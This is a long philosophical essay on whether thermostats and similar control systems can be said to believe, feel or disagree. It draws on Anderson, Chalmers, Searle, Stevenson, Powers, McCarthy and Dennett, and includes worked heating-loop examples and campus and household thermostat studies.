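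Anderson's argument begins with Robby, a robot that behaves intelligently but feels nothing. Its owner, John, built it to mine a medicinal compound on a distant planet. When the market for the compound collapses, John moves Robby to another planet where, by luck, its detector responds to a valuable solvent instead. Robby still announces that it has found the medicine. John fits one cheap translator between Robby's language centre and its voice, and another behind its microphones. Robby now says aloud that it wants to mine solvent, but the sentences inside it still mention medicine.

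Robby seems to want the solvent if the translators are part of the robot, and the medicine if they are separate devices. Anderson calls this the *composition problem* and thinks that nothing about how the robot works can settle it without an arbitrary choice.

Thermostats have a small version of this problem. A lamp that warms the strip seems to interfere with the thermostat from outside, but many mechanical thermostats contain a tiny electric heater that does much the same thing. It warms the strip while the furnace is running, so that the furnace stops early and the room doesn't overshoot the set temperature. We call the heater part of the thermostat because the manufacturer put it there for that purpose.

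In Anderson's second case, he kidnaps his neighbour Sally and takes her to a planet where her senses fail in a way that makes her believe she is at home growing flowers. She is really mining the solvent, and translators in her brain make her words fit the mining. It would be outrageous to say she now wants to mine. If she discovers the truth after 50 years, she can rightly say that he wronged her. Anderson concludes that what she wants depends on her conscious states, which also make her a moral patient.

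Anderson is clearly right that Sally still wants to grow flowers, but her moral status may not be the explanation. Her memories of her garden and her plans for the spring also connect her thoughts with flowers. He says that it matters to Sally that we interpret her properly, but she could hardly care about that unless she already had thoughts about something. He also considers a conscious being whose experiences are all neither good nor bad, and is unsure whether one is possible. If such a being had no moral status, his theory would imply that it couldn't believe that a window was open, even if it saw the window clearly.

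Anderson has another argument in case his theory of belief is false. John has 25 relatives who will lose their home if Robby doesn't mine the solvent. Anderson asks how much John should worry about frustrating Robby's desires if they are real but Robby has no feelings. He expects that we would treat Robby more like a thermostat than like a person. That seems likely, but it concerns what we would care about, and Robby could still have beliefs. It does show that proving a thermostat had a belief wouldn't prove we owed it anything.

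### Chalmers on being a thermostat

In *Toward a Theory of Consciousness*, part of *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers asks what it is like to be a thermostat. He explores the idea that information has both a physical aspect and an experienced one. He uses "information" to mean differences that make a difference, which exist wherever one thing causes another. If all information has an experienced aspect, very simple devices have experiences.

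Chalmers's thermostat has three information states, which lead to heating, cooling and no action. If an experience corresponds to each, the thermostat has three different experiences with no further structure. He suggests comparing them to seeing only black, only white and only grey, but then says that even this is far too rich, because a thermostat has nothing like a visual field.

To make this seem less crazy, Chalmers starts with people and works down to simpler systems. Dogs seem to be conscious, and so do mice, which can tell many things apart by sight and smell. He sees no reason for experience to stop at lizards, fish or slugs, as long as their perception is still fairly complex. If it did stop, either rich experience would suddenly give way to none, or animals that perceived a great deal would experience very little of it. Fish and slugs make many distinctions, so their experience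 is probably not the simplest kind. He thinks the natural place to find the simplest kind is a system that makes only one or two distinctions and acts on them, such as a thermostat.

In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers looks for a requirement that would rule out experience in systems as simple as a thermostat. The ability to report an experience is too strict a requirement, because dogs can't do it, and the ability to think about one's own experiences also seems too strict. Complexity explains nothing unless somebody can say what it is for. He imagines an injured creature that has lost every sense except the ability to feel hot and cold. It would still have experiences, even though it could distinguish no more than a thermostat does.

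Chalmers has further reasons for taking the idea seriously. He doubts that consciousness has borderline cases, as baldness does. If he is right and experience begins at some level of complexity, then adding a single part must at some point make a system conscious, and any particular point seems arbitrary. He also thinks experience is a fundamental property, and the other known fundamental properties, such as mass, are found in simple things everywhere.

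The descent shows less than it seems to, because something can get simpler at each step and then disappear. If ten people are having a conversation and leave one at a time, the conversation gets simpler with each departure, but it ends when one person is left, because a conversation needs at least two. Chalmers could fairly ask what experience needs in the same way, since nobody has identified it. But not knowing where experience stops doesn't give us a reason to think that it reaches the thermostat.

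We also don't know which experiences our thermostat would have. Its switch has two positions, while its strip can bend to any degree between them. Chalmers says a thermostat, unlike a rock, has a standard set of information states because we pick it out as a device that processes information. But he admits that we can usually divide up the same causes and effects in several slightly different ways, so the unrestricted idea might imply many slightly different experiences in one device. He finds this harder to accept than experience in simple systems. He also doesn't know whether a thermostat would experience anything while its state stayed the same, as ours does for an hour at a time.

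Chalmers says that the thermostat isn't self-conscious or in the least intelligent, and that he wouldn't claim it can think. He asks readers to imagine only an unarticulated "flash" of experience, with no concepts or thoughts. Wilson reads him as also denying that it learns or wants anything. In a later paper on AI systems, Chalmers allows it a goal, but in a broad sense that may not require a mind. On this view, whatever the thermostat experienced at 18.9 °C would not be a thought that the room was cold or a wish that it were warmer.

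### Searle on the right causal powers

Chalmers challenges anyone who finds the idea of conscious thermostats crazy to say what thermostats lack. Searle (1997) answers in *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, a review of Chalmers's book, that they lack the necessary causal powers. He argues that brains cause consciousness through specific biological mechanisms that we don't yet fully understand. Anything else that causes consciousness must have at least the minimum power that brains have to cause it, just as a diesel engine needs enough power if it is to drive a car as fast as a petrol engine does. Searle allows that a conscious thermostat is not a contradiction, but he thinks the one on his wall has too little structure to be even a remote candidate.

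The comparison with engines helps Searle less than it seems to, because a moped has a small fraction of a car's power and still moves. Chalmers doesn't suggest that a thermostat's experience is anything like a person's, so the question is how little is enough for the faintest experience. Searle can't answer that, because he agrees that nobody knows how brains produce consciousness.

Searle also points out that very different physical systems can serve as thermostats. Some use a metal strip, others use expanding mercury, and you could pay someone to watch a thermometer and work the furnace by hand. That person would be conscious, but she would be just as conscious doing something else. So if consciousness depends on particular physical mechanisms, being a thermostat is irrelevant to whether something is conscious. Chalmers denies that consciousness depends on such mechanisms. He thinks a law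 restricting it to biological cells would be as arbitrary as one restricting it to Australians.

Chalmers replied in *Response to Searle* (1997), a letter to the *New York Review of Books*. He agrees that a conscious system must have the power to produce consciousness, but calls this trivial. He says they disagree about whether a thermostat has enough structure, and that Searle gives no argument that it doesn't. He also says Searle misdescribes his position, because Chalmers explored the view that consciousness is everywhere without accepting it.

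In a longer reply on his website, Chalmers explains that his pages about the thermostat develop only one of two options. On the other, only some kinds of information have an experienced aspect, and the kind in a thermostat may not be among them. He thinks the whole theory of information and experience is more likely wrong than right. Searle had said that the only systems we know to be conscious have a certain sort of nervous system. Chalmers agrees, but says this means only that we don't know whether simpler systems are conscious.

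Chalmers is right that Searle hasn't proved that thermostats feel nothing. But Searle doesn't need a proof to think it very unlikely that they feel anything, and Chalmers's replies contain no new evidence that they do.

### What would a thermostat use consciousness for?

Wilson gives a biological reason for thinking it unlikely that a thermostat feels anything. She argues that consciousness is an adaptation of animals that move around and protect themselves, and that it helps them do things that are difficult to automate, such as attending to a sudden event, learning a new skill or rehearsing an action. She thinks worms and insects may well have it, but she doubts that corals feel pain, because they are fixed to the sea floor and couldn't get away from whatever was hurting them. A thermostat couldn't move away from a candle placed under it either.

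Some of Wilson's evidence comes from people with blindsight, whose brain damage leaves them able to respond to things they don't consciously see. According to her, such a patient can post a letter through a horizontal or a vertical slot, but doesn't know what to do when faced with one of each. She takes this to suggest that consciousness is sometimes necessary for making decisions. A thermostat never faces a decision of this kind, because only one response is available to it at each threshold. Wilson recognizes that the evidence is indirect, since the patient's unconscious processing may be damaged too.

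Wilson also imagines herself in the thermostat's place. If she couldn't speak and her behaviour were only as flexible as a thermostat's, others could reasonably conclude that she was unconscious. She calls this a sensible but incomplete answer to Chalmers. It is incomplete because some paralysed people are fully conscious and can do even less than a thermostat. But we have other evidence that they are conscious, including their human brains and often a long history of talking and moving.

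Wilson mainly argues that it would be astonishing if consciousness turned up in things that had no use for it. Chalmers could reply that rocks have mass but no use for it. Wilson herself considers the similar example of weight. Natural selection didn't produce weight, since everything with mass has it, but selection did adjust how much elephants and mice weigh. If experience is fundamental, selection might likewise have organized it in animals without creating it. Her argument is therefore more convincing to someone who already thinks consciousness is a biological trait than to someone who thinks it is more like mass. She allows that artificial animals might be conscious one day, so being made by people wouldn't by itself rule a thermostat out.

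### Mattering, feeling and believing

These views disagree about a great deal, but between them they describe several things that would have only some of what people have.

| Case | Does it believe anything? | Can things go well or badly for it? | Does it feel anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robby, if Anderson's theory of belief is false | Yes | Not in a way that matters much morally | No |
| A thermostat, if all information has an experienced aspect | It doesn't think | Not shown | Yes, a bare flash |
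| A coral, according to Wilson | She doesn't say | Yes, since some things harm it | Probably not pain |
| Anderson's neutral conscious being | Disputed | Perhaps not | Yes, but nothing good or bad |

Some philosophers would object to parts of this table. Searle holds that only systems capable of consciousness have beliefs or desires. He accepts unconscious beliefs, but only of a kind that could have been conscious. Chalmers thinks unconscious wants can explain what someone does just as conscious ones can. If Searle is right, showing that thermostats are incapable of consciousness would also show that they believe nothing. On the hedonic theory, it would show that they want nothing.

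Even if every belief requires a capacity for consciousness, a system could have that capacity and no beliefs. If we discovered that a thermostat has a flash of experience whenever the room falls below 19 °C, we would still have to find out whether the flash was unpleasant and whether it was about the room.

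## When do two thermostats disagree?

Two thermostats with different settings in the same room work against each other, and they can look like a couple arguing about the heating. Whether they also disagree depends on what disagreement is, and philosophers have distinguished several kinds.

### Two dials in one room

Suppose it is 0 °C outside the same leaky room as before. Thermostat A runs the heater and is set to 22 °C, so it starts heating below 21 °C and stops above 23 °C. Thermostat B runs a cooler exactly as strong as the heater and is set to 18 °C, so it starts cooling above 19 °C and stops below 17 °C.

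If the room starts at 20 °C, both machines come on. They cancel out, so the room cools as if neither were running, and after 10 ln(20/17), or about 1.6 hours, it gets down to 17 °C and the cooler stops. The heater is still on. It warms the room along

T(t) = 40 − 23e^(−0.1t)

which reaches 19 °C after 10 ln(23/21), or 0.91 hours. Then the cooler comes back on, and the room takes 10 ln(19/17), or 1.11 hours, to get down to 17 °C again. This cycle repeats for as long as the weather lasts. The cooler runs about 55% of the time, and the heater never stops, because the room never gets to 23 °C.

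B seems to have won, since the room is where its dial says it should be. But B couldn't have kept it there alone. If we unplugged the heater, the room would fall towards 0 °C, and all B can do is cool. The result also depends on the weather:

| Outside | A's heater | B's cooler | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | Always on | On 55% of the time | 17 to 19 °C |
| 20 °C | Always on | Always on | 20 °C |
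| 30 °C | On 80% of the time | Always on | 21 to 23 °C |

The room stays near B's setting in cold weather and near A's in hot weather, so if this is an argument, its outcome depends on the season.

### Kinds of disagreement

In the 1940s, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson divided disagreements into two broad kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates them with a couple called Smith and Jones. If Smith believes their anniversary is in June and Jones believes it is in July, they have a *disagreement in belief*, because the two beliefs can't both be true. If Smith wants to eat somewhere with music and Jones wants to eat somewhere quiet, they have a *disagreement in attitude*, because they can't both get what they want if they eat together. People can disagree in attitude while agreeing about the facts. In one of Stevenson's examples, a mother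 doesn't want her son John to play football because it is dangerous, and John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway.

Stevenson added that people disagree only if they aren't content to leave each other's belief or attitude alone, and that otherwise they merely differ. The philosopher Michael Ridge objected that two people can disagree without knowing about each other, which seems right. For example, a doctor in Lima and a doctor in Oslo who have never heard of each other may disagree about how to treat a fever.

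In 2009, Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne distinguished *being in* disagreement, which is a state, from *having* a disagreement, which is an activity. The two doctors are in disagreement but aren't having one. According to *Interworld Disagreement*, the activity requires some interaction and depends on people's attitudes towards each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Stevenson was more interested in the activity. People can also have a disagreement without being in one. Cohnitz and Marques point out in *Disagreements* that people sometimes argue because they haven't noticed that their beliefs are compatible.

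The philosopher John MacFarlane makes a further distinction within disagreement as a state. Two beliefs are not *cotenable* if nobody who holds one could accept the other without changing her mind. In a reply to critics, MacFarlane (2021), in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, insists that this is quite different from two attitudes that can't both be satisfied. If Tom and Priya each want to have the only desk by the radiator, either could take on the other's desire without changing anything, since it is the same desire, but only one of them can get the desk. If Ahmed wants to work in the warm office and his colleague wants to work in the cold one, neither could coherently take on the other's desire as well as his own, but both can have what they want.

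If a dial setting is something like a desire about the room, A and B fail both of these tests. No single thermostat could be set to keep one room at both 22 and 18 °C, and no room can be at both temperatures at once. A and B therefore look like a clear case of disagreement in attitude.

### The same behaviour with both dials at 20

Now suppose both dials are set to 20 °C, but A's sensor reads 2 degrees too low and B's reads 2 degrees too high. When the room is at 20 °C, A's reading is 18 and B's is 22. A turns on the heater when its reading drops below 19, which happens when the room is below 21, and turns it off when the room is above 23. B turns on the cooler when the room is above 19 and turns it off when the room is below 17.

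These are the same four switching temperatures as before, so the heater and the cooler run at exactly the same times. The algebra shows why. Let r be the set point, T the room's temperature, and b the sensor's bias, so that the reading is T + b. The error signal is then

e = r − (T + b) = (r − b) − T

The set point and the bias enter the error signal only through r − b, and this is the same in both set-ups:

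| Thermostat | Dial (r) | Sensor bias (b) | r − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accurate sensor | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| A, faulty sensor | 20 | −2 | 22 |
| B, accurate sensor | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| B, faulty sensor | 20 | +2 | 18 |

Suppose the reading is a belief about the room and the set point is a desire. If the sensors are accurate and the set points differ, A and B agree about how warm the room is but want different temperatures. If the set points match and faulty sensors make the readings differ, they want the same temperature but disagree about how warm the room is. These are Stevenson's two kinds of disagreement, and here they produce exactly the same behaviour in any weather.

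Disagreements can also cancel out. A thermostat set to 22 whose sensor reads 2 degrees high and one set to 18 whose sensor reads 2 degrees low would both act like an accurate thermostat set to 20. If we keep talking this way, they disagree about both the temperature and what it should be, but nobody could tell by watching the room. Two people's disagreements can also cancel out. Two neighbours might both vote against a new road, one because she expects it to bring traffic, which she hates, and the other because he owns the petrol station and expects the road to take traffic away.

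### What could tell the two cases apart?

Experiments on the loop don't show whether thermostat A's sensor is accurate. If we turn A's dial up by one degree, both of its switching temperatures rise by one degree, whether the sensor is accurate or not. If a lamp next to A warms its strip by 5 degrees, both switching temperatures fall by 5 degrees. Powers's test for what a system controls will therefore give the same result in both cases.

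We could look inside an electronic thermostat, which stores its set point and its reading as two separate numbers that an engineer can check. This is harder with a metal strip and a contact. If somebody has bent the bracket that holds the strip, so that the strip touches the contact 2 degrees sooner as it cools, we could say either that the thermostat reads 2 degrees too low or that its setting is 2 degrees higher than the number on the dial.

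One way to decide whether two thermostats differ in belief or in aim is to ask how they were meant to work. If the factory's drawings show a straight bracket, the bend is a fault in the sensor. Dretske and Millikan could accept this answer, since they both explain error by what a thing is for. Repairers think this way too. They fix a faulty sensor without asking, but they check with the owner before changing the dial. The drawback is that the answer may then depend on a factory drawing. If lightning had assembled two thermostats from scrap, there would be no such drawing, so there might be no answer for them.

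A better way is to look for something else that uses the reading. Suppose A also has a frost alarm that goes off when its reading drops below 5. If A's sensor reads 2 degrees low, the alarm will go off when the room is at 7 °C, but if the sensor is accurate and the dial is at 22, it will go off at 5 °C. A screen that displays the reading would also help, since a sensor that reads 2 degrees low would make it show 18 when another thermometer shows 20.

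A faulty sensor is a simpler explanation than a working sensor combined with an alarm that happens to be set to 7 and a display that happens to be printed wrongly. The second explanation requires three coincidences, and this kind of explanation becomes less plausible the more uses a reading has.

We distinguish people's beliefs from their desires in much the same way. If Maria turns up the heating because she thinks the room is cold, and not just because she likes it warm, she will probably also expect the butter to be hard and tell her guests to wear jumpers. An ordinary thermostat uses its reading only to control the heating, so its behaviour shows us only the difference between the reading and the set point.

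*Classroom TherMOOstat Stories* describes a case of faulty sensors at the University of California, Davis, where staff use students' reports on classroom temperatures. Staff received 30 complaints of warmth from one building in 15 minutes. The sensors were registering 38 °F (3 °C) when the room was at 78 °F (26 °C), so the system was heating it. A system with accurate sensors and a set point 40 °F too high would have done the same. Staff could tell the sensors were at fault because they could compare the reading with the room.

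Even when one sensor is faulty, the two thermostats disagree in belief only if their readings are about the room. MacFarlane says that two people don't disagree when one says "I am cold" and the other says "I am not cold", because each is talking about himself. Likewise, if A's state means only that A's strip has bent a certain distance, and B's state means the same about B's strip, both are right and neither contradicts the other.

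### Powers on conflict

Powers's account of what happens between A and B doesn't depend on any of this. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013), a blog post, quotes it from his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. Two control systems conflict when they act to keep the same quantity at different reference levels, his term for set points. Each can correct its error only by causing an error in the other, and the two errors can never both be zero. Powers compares this with two people who arrive at opposite sides of a swinging door. Each feels the door move the wrong way and pushes harder, whereas two rocks that rolled against each other would stop.

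Powers also claimed that better control systems have worse conflicts. A and B can't show this, because their machines are either on or off, but controllers that vary their output smoothly can. Suppose it is 20 °C outside. Let p be the temperature that both sensors read, and suppose that A adds G(22 − p) degrees to the room while B takes away G(p − 18), where G measures how strongly each responds to an error. Then

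p = 20 + G(22 − p) − G(p − 18)

which gives p = 20 whatever G is. Each controller is 2 degrees away from its set point and responds with an output of 2G.

| G | Room with A alone | Room with both | Output of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.67 °C | 20 °C | 10 degrees |
| 50 | 21.96 °C | 20 °C | 100 degrees |

By itself, the controller with the higher G gets the room closer to its target of 22 °C. When the two controllers conflict, raising G increases each one's output tenfold, but the room stays at 20 °C, the same temperature as with both switched off.

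Powers was mainly interested in conflicts within one person's brain, and he thought the worst thing about them was that they put parts of the brain out of action as effectively as cutting them out with a knife. The two on-off thermostats illustrate this. If the room starts at 20 °C and the outside temperature stays between 17 and 23 °C, the heater and the cooler both run all the time and cancel out. The room drifts to the outside temperature, just as it would without them, except that they use electricity.

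### Are incompatible aims enough for disagreement?

Many philosophers have dropped Stevenson's requirement that people who disagree must want to change each other's minds. For them, a disagreement in attitude is a pair of attitudes that can't both be satisfied, which is close to Powers's definition of conflict. If a set point counts as an attitude, A and B disagree on this view.

However, this view counts too many things as disagreements, even among people. Two chess players each want to win, and they can't both win. They may still agree about everything, including which of them is the better player and that each ought to try to win. We would normally call them opponents, and it would be strange for one to tell the other "I disagree with you" on the grounds that he wanted to win too.

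Defining disagreement as wanting things that can't all happen also misses some disagreements. Suppose two museum visitors disagree about whether a painting is ugly, but neither wants to buy it, move it or look at it again. Everything that either of them wants can happen, so the definition wouldn't count this as a disagreement.

MacFarlane's remark that disagreeing with someone requires thinking that "they've got it wrong" distinguishes these cases better. Each visitor thinks the other has got the painting wrong, while a chess player needn't think her opponent has got anything wrong. A thermostat can't think that another thermostat has got something wrong, because it has no state that is about the other thermostat. But this requirement may be too strict for disagreement as a state, since the doctors in Lima and Oslo have never thought anything about each other either. At most, we can reasonably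 ask that each doctor would think the other was wrong if she learned about the other.

A defender of the simpler view could instead limit it to attitudes about how some shared thing should be. This would exclude the chess players, since each wants something for himself, but include John and his mother, who both care whether John plays football. It would also seem to include A and B, because both dials concern the same room.

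*Disagreement without belief* (2021) describes a family of views on which people disagree only when their beliefs contradict each other, are inconsistent, or can't both be true. On these views, A and B might disagree if their sensors are faulty but not if the sensors are accurate, even though the heater and the cooler work against each other and the room behaves in exactly the same way in both cases.

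### King Hall and 112 homes in Ohio

A case like that of A and B occurred in room 1001 of King Hall at UC Davis. Thirteen people reported in September that the room was chilly or cold, and twelve more did in October. Staff found that one air unit was cooling the room while a second was heating it. They reset the units so they would communicate, then went to the room to change the set points to 70 °F (21 °C).

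The staff found four units working against each other in an overheated room in another building, Olson Hall. They explain that when a room has several units, one should be the "parent" and control the others, its "children". Nobody had set this up properly there. After the staff reprogrammed the units, complaints fell from 25 in April to two in May.

People who share a thermostat have more ways to deal with a disagreement than two thermostats do. Caldwell (2019), in *First look at thermostat wars suggests women may be losing these battles*, reports on a study led by Nicole Sintov of Ohio State University that covered 112 households in central Ohio. For at least a week, one person in each household kept a daily diary of who had adjusted the thermostat and what anyone had said about the temperature. The researchers sorted the interactions into three types. In an *agreement*, people agreed about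 their comfort and about what to do with the thermostat. In a *compromise*, they disagreed at first but ended up agreeing. In a *conflict*, they still disagreed at the end.

People were more likely to adjust the thermostat after agreements and compromises, while conflicts were associated with fewer adjustments. Sintov calls this a stalemate and says the reason is unknown. One person may have put on a sweater while another opened a window, or one may have taken charge of the thermostat and ignored everybody else. Either would differ from the conflicts Powers describes, in which each side keeps pushing harder on the same thing. People who disagree about the thermostat can warm or cool themselves instead of changing the room's temperature. They may also care more about avoiding an argument than about a difference of 2 degrees.

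In the diaries, men reported more agreements and compromises than women did, and women reported slightly more conflicts. Sintov suggests that a woman may see a conflict where a man sees a compromise. If so, a couple could disagree about the thermostat and also about whether they had settled the matter. Stevenson would call the second a disagreement in belief, since it is about what their attitudes are. The study couldn't check whether couples disagreed in this way because it had only one diary from each household.

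According to *Having a Disagreement*, philosophers have mostly studied disagreement as a state and have rarely asked which attitudes and actions make up the activity of disagreeing. People in the Ohio diaries disagree by saying what they would like, giving reasons, giving way, taking charge, or dropping the subject. The air units at UC Davis do something like giving way and taking charge, but not the rest, and only because somebody programmed them to.

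Giving way is also different for thermostats, because a person who gives way can still disagree. When MacFarlane stops arguing with a neighbour who denies that people are changing the climate, the two of them still disagree. A man who lets his wife set the thermostat may still think the house is too hot, and may say so again next week. Once a child unit in Olson Hall takes its instructions from the parent, it has no view of its own to bring up again.

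### What A and B are missing

Two parties can disagree about a room only if they both have that room in mind. Ahmed can go home, think about the office, and still disagree with his colleague by telling her on the phone that it is too cold to work in. Thermostat A can't do this because, as Dennett's example of the water tank and the train showed, it is related to a room only while it is connected there. A and B have opposing effects on the same room because we installed them both there.

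A also can't distinguish B from the weather. When B's cooler is running, it takes 4 degrees an hour out of the room, the same effect as if the air outside were 40 degrees colder. A keeps the heater on in either case. In Powers's terms, B is a disturbance to A, as a sugary meal is to the body's control of blood sugar in an example from The Psychologist. We don't say that a thermostat disagrees with the winter, even though a cold enough winter would affect A in the same way B does.

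Conflicting guidance can be easier to handle when the receiver can tell who is giving it. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* gives the example of a blindfolded boy called Harry, whose friends call "warmer" as he gets closer to a hidden goal and "colder" as he moves away. John is guiding him to a red ball, while Frank is guiding him to a green one on the opposite side of the room. Harry can pick one friend and ignore the other if he can tell their voices apart. Otherwise, he hears "warmer" and "colder" at the same time and may never reach either ball.

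Suppose an engineer connects A and B so that they share their readings and both use the average. If their faulty sensors read 18 and 22 in a room at 20 °C, the average, 20, is correct. Both dials are also set to 20, so A now heats below 19 and stops above 21, while B cools above 21 and stops below 19. When it is 0 °C outside, the heater runs for an hour and then the cooler runs for 20 minutes. This is still wasteful, and most engineers would set the cooling a few degrees higher. But the two machines no longer run at the same time, and the room stays within about a degree of both dials.

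If the sensors are accurate and the dials are at 22 and 18, averaging the readings changes nothing, because both are already 20. The heater and the cooler keep working against each other. So exchanging readings separates the two cases, which we couldn't tell apart from A and B's behavior alone. Stevenson made the same point about people. A union and a company arguing about wages may come to agree about the cost of living and the company's profits and still want different things.

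If the thermostats average their error signals instead of their readings, the room ends up near 20 °C in both cases, and we can no longer tell the cases apart. With the dials at 22 and 18, neither thermostat has given anything up for a reason, although the result looks like one of the compromises in the Ohio study. A single thermostat set to 20 would have produced the same result.

Averaging readings is more like what people do when they learn that someone disagrees with them. If Ahmed's colleague tells him that the office feels warm to her, he may become less sure that it is cold, but only if he thinks that she means the same office and is in a position to know. A does not check either condition, so if the engineer accidentally connects it to a sensor in the kitchen freezer, it will average the freezer's −18 °C with its own reading and heat the room without stopping.

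An engineer could build a better thermostat that compared the two sensors over several days, found that opening the office window affected only one of them, and stopped using the other. It would then have a reason of sorts for ignoring the other sensor's readings. That would be closer to rejecting someone else's opinion than anything A and B do with a heater and a cooler, but it would also involve much more than comparing a temperature with a set point.

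## What is meant when a part of a system is said to think or disagree?

McCarthy's own house had three thermostats, and at one point it was too hot upstairs. One thermostat upstairs and another downstairs told a central system when to let hot water flow to their parts of the house, and a third turned the furnace on and off to keep the water at the right temperature. As McCarthy tells it, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat "mistakenly believed" that it was too cold upstairs, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither had made a mistake. The "downstairs controller" had tried to turn off the flow of water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. (He doesn't explain why the downstairs controller was in charge of water going upstairs.)

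People say that parts of many systems, including brains, think or disagree. Whether this is true depends on what they mean.

### What the belief talk did for the repair

Asking what the thermostats believed gave McCarthy two places to look for the fault and a way to test each suspected belief. If the upstairs thermostat believed that it was cold, it would be calling for heat in a hot room, and a thermometer next to it would show a higher temperature than its sensor did. If the furnace thermostat believed that the water was too cold, the water in the tank would be hotter than the thermostat's setting.

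The furnace thermostat is unlikely to be the reason the rooms stay hot. Water that is too hot warms the rooms faster, but a working upstairs thermostat would then shut off the flow sooner. The rooms might overshoot a little, but they wouldn't stay hot. We work this out by tracing where the water goes, and attributing beliefs to the furnace thermostat doesn't help.

The question offered a choice between two false beliefs, so it left out the stuck valve. McCarthy includes this case by saying that the controller "tried" and "couldn't". A plumber would learn just as much from "It sent the signal to close, and the valve stayed open".

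McCarthy was more interested in what the system didn't know. It couldn't turn off the water, but he saw no reason to say that it knew it couldn't, and it had no way to tell anyone. The household coped by turning everything off until the whole house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. He said the system was physically able to do the same, even if it lacked the knowledge or the will. He wanted a system that would notice when its actions failed, report the failure and adapt. That specification is useful even to an engineer who thinks machines know nothing. She could fit a flow meter and have the system send a message if water was still moving a minute after the command to stop.

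### Four readings of one sentence

Suppose another house has one boiler, which runs when either of two thermostats calls for heat. Tom has set the upstairs dial to 22 °C, Maria has set the downstairs dial to 18 °C, and the whole house is at 20 °C. The upstairs thermostat calls for heat and the downstairs one doesn't. A guest remarks that the upstairs thermostat disagrees with the downstairs one, which could mean any of these things:

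| Reading | Paraphrase | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | One thermostat thinks the house is too cold and the other thinks it isn't, as two people might | Both have beliefs of the kind people have, about the same house, and the beliefs can't both be true |
| Minimal | Each is in a very simple state of the same kind as a belief, and the two states conflict | The states really are about the house, and at least one is wrong, even if neither thermostat can reason or feel |
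| As-if | They act as two people who disagreed about the heating would | The comparison fits what they do well enough to be useful |
| Shorthand | Tom and Maria want the house at different temperatures | Tom and Maria do want that, and the dials show it |

One of these readings can be true when the other is false. If Maria lives alone and set both dials herself, having forgotten about the one upstairs, the thermostats still act as if they disagreed, but no two people disagree. If Tom and Maria are still arguing about the heating after somebody has disconnected both thermostats, the shorthand is true, but the thermostats no longer act as if they disagreed. Searle's remark that our tools are extensions of our purposes best fits the shorthand reading.

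The minimal reading is harder to distinguish from the as-if reading, because the thermostats behave the same way on both. On the minimal reading, a thermostat has a small amount of what Maria has, as a puddle has a small amount of what is in a lake. On the as-if reading it has none, just as a painting of a lake contains no water. Someone who prefers the minimal reading therefore has to say what the thermostat and Maria share.

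### Parts that get less and less clever

In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky tries to explain how a mind could consist of parts that have no minds. He calls these parts "agents" and says that each can only do some simple thing that needs "no mind or thought at all". Yet he describes them in mental terms. Once, when he was getting sleepy over a problem, he kept himself going by imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Minsky says that his agency for Work "exploited Anger to stop Sleep". Work had to use Anger because it couldn't turn Sleep off directly. If it could, he thinks, we would quickly wear our bodies out.

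Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, explains how words like "think" and "disagree" might be harmless when applied to a part of a system. He quotes his 1978 account of a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English. She divides the job among "evaluators, rememberers, discriminators, overseers and the like", which are in effect little people inside the machine. She then divides each of them into smaller, less clever ones, until each only has to add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do.

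In Dennett's method of explaining a system through its simpler parts, a thermostat belongs at the lowest level. Suppose a house controller decides when to heat. One part remembers the family's habits, another forecasts the weather, and a third judges whether the room is cold. The third part is a device that compares 18.9 with 19. If that comparison required a real opinion, the explanation would fail, because we would still have an opinion to explain. The method therefore works only if we can describe the lowest level without mental words, so it doesn't support using them for the thermostat.

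Dennett still thinks this is basically right, but he came to regret comparing the parts to a committee. He now thinks that neurons compete for energy and raw materials. In a computer, every circuit gets as much power as it needs, so none has anything to care about. A thermostat is like those circuits, because the house supplies its electricity however badly it controls the temperature. Dennett also limits what he attributes to neurons, saying that if individual neurons are conscious, "then so is athlete's foot".

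### Does the engine fly?

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett (not Jonathan Bennett, who proposed the unity condition) and the philosopher Peter Hacker think it is a mistake to describe parts of the brain in mental terms. They call this the *mereological fallacy* (mereology is the study of parts and wholes) because it ascribes to a part what makes sense only of the whole. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) point out that an aeroplane flies but its engines don't, even though flying is a wholly mechanical process. They apply the same reasoning to belief, which they ascribe to a woman and not to her brain. They allow some exceptions, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch.

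One argument against saying that a part of a system thinks relies on how we tell that somebody believes something. If a small girl sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it there, that is good evidence that she thinks the cat is under the sofa. No part of her brain can walk over to the sofa, or look puzzled if the cat isn't there.

Dennett agrees that no part of a brain has a full belief. But he says that a child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor before she fully understands what doctors are, and that part of a brain can likewise sort of believe that there is an open door ahead. Bennett and Hacker accept this about the child, who can at least answer questions and point to her father's office. They compare saying it about a brain to calling brains "sort of oceans" because both have waves, and they ask whether sort of believing something gives a brain a reason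 to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

The joke is unfair to Dennett, because the parts he has in mind do some of what beliefs do, while no part of a brain does anything an ocean does. But it raises a good question about what "sort of" means. If someone says that a part "sort of" believes something, or that a thermostat has thin beliefs, we don't know how this differs from ordinary belief until they say which of the usual inferences still hold.

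The charge of confusing part and whole doesn't apply to McCarthy's thermostats, however. Bennett and Hacker say that mental talk about computers is mistaken but doesn't commit this fallacy, and a thermostat isn't part of a creature that thinks. Ahmed's fever is a better example of the fallacy. If a doctor told him that his brain thinks he is too cold, then on Bennett and Hacker's view she would be ascribing to his brain something that only Ahmed can do. She could say instead that his body is now regulating its temperature to 39 °C rather than 37, which avoids the fallacy and also tells him how far the target has risen.

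### Figdor: the same word for people and neurons

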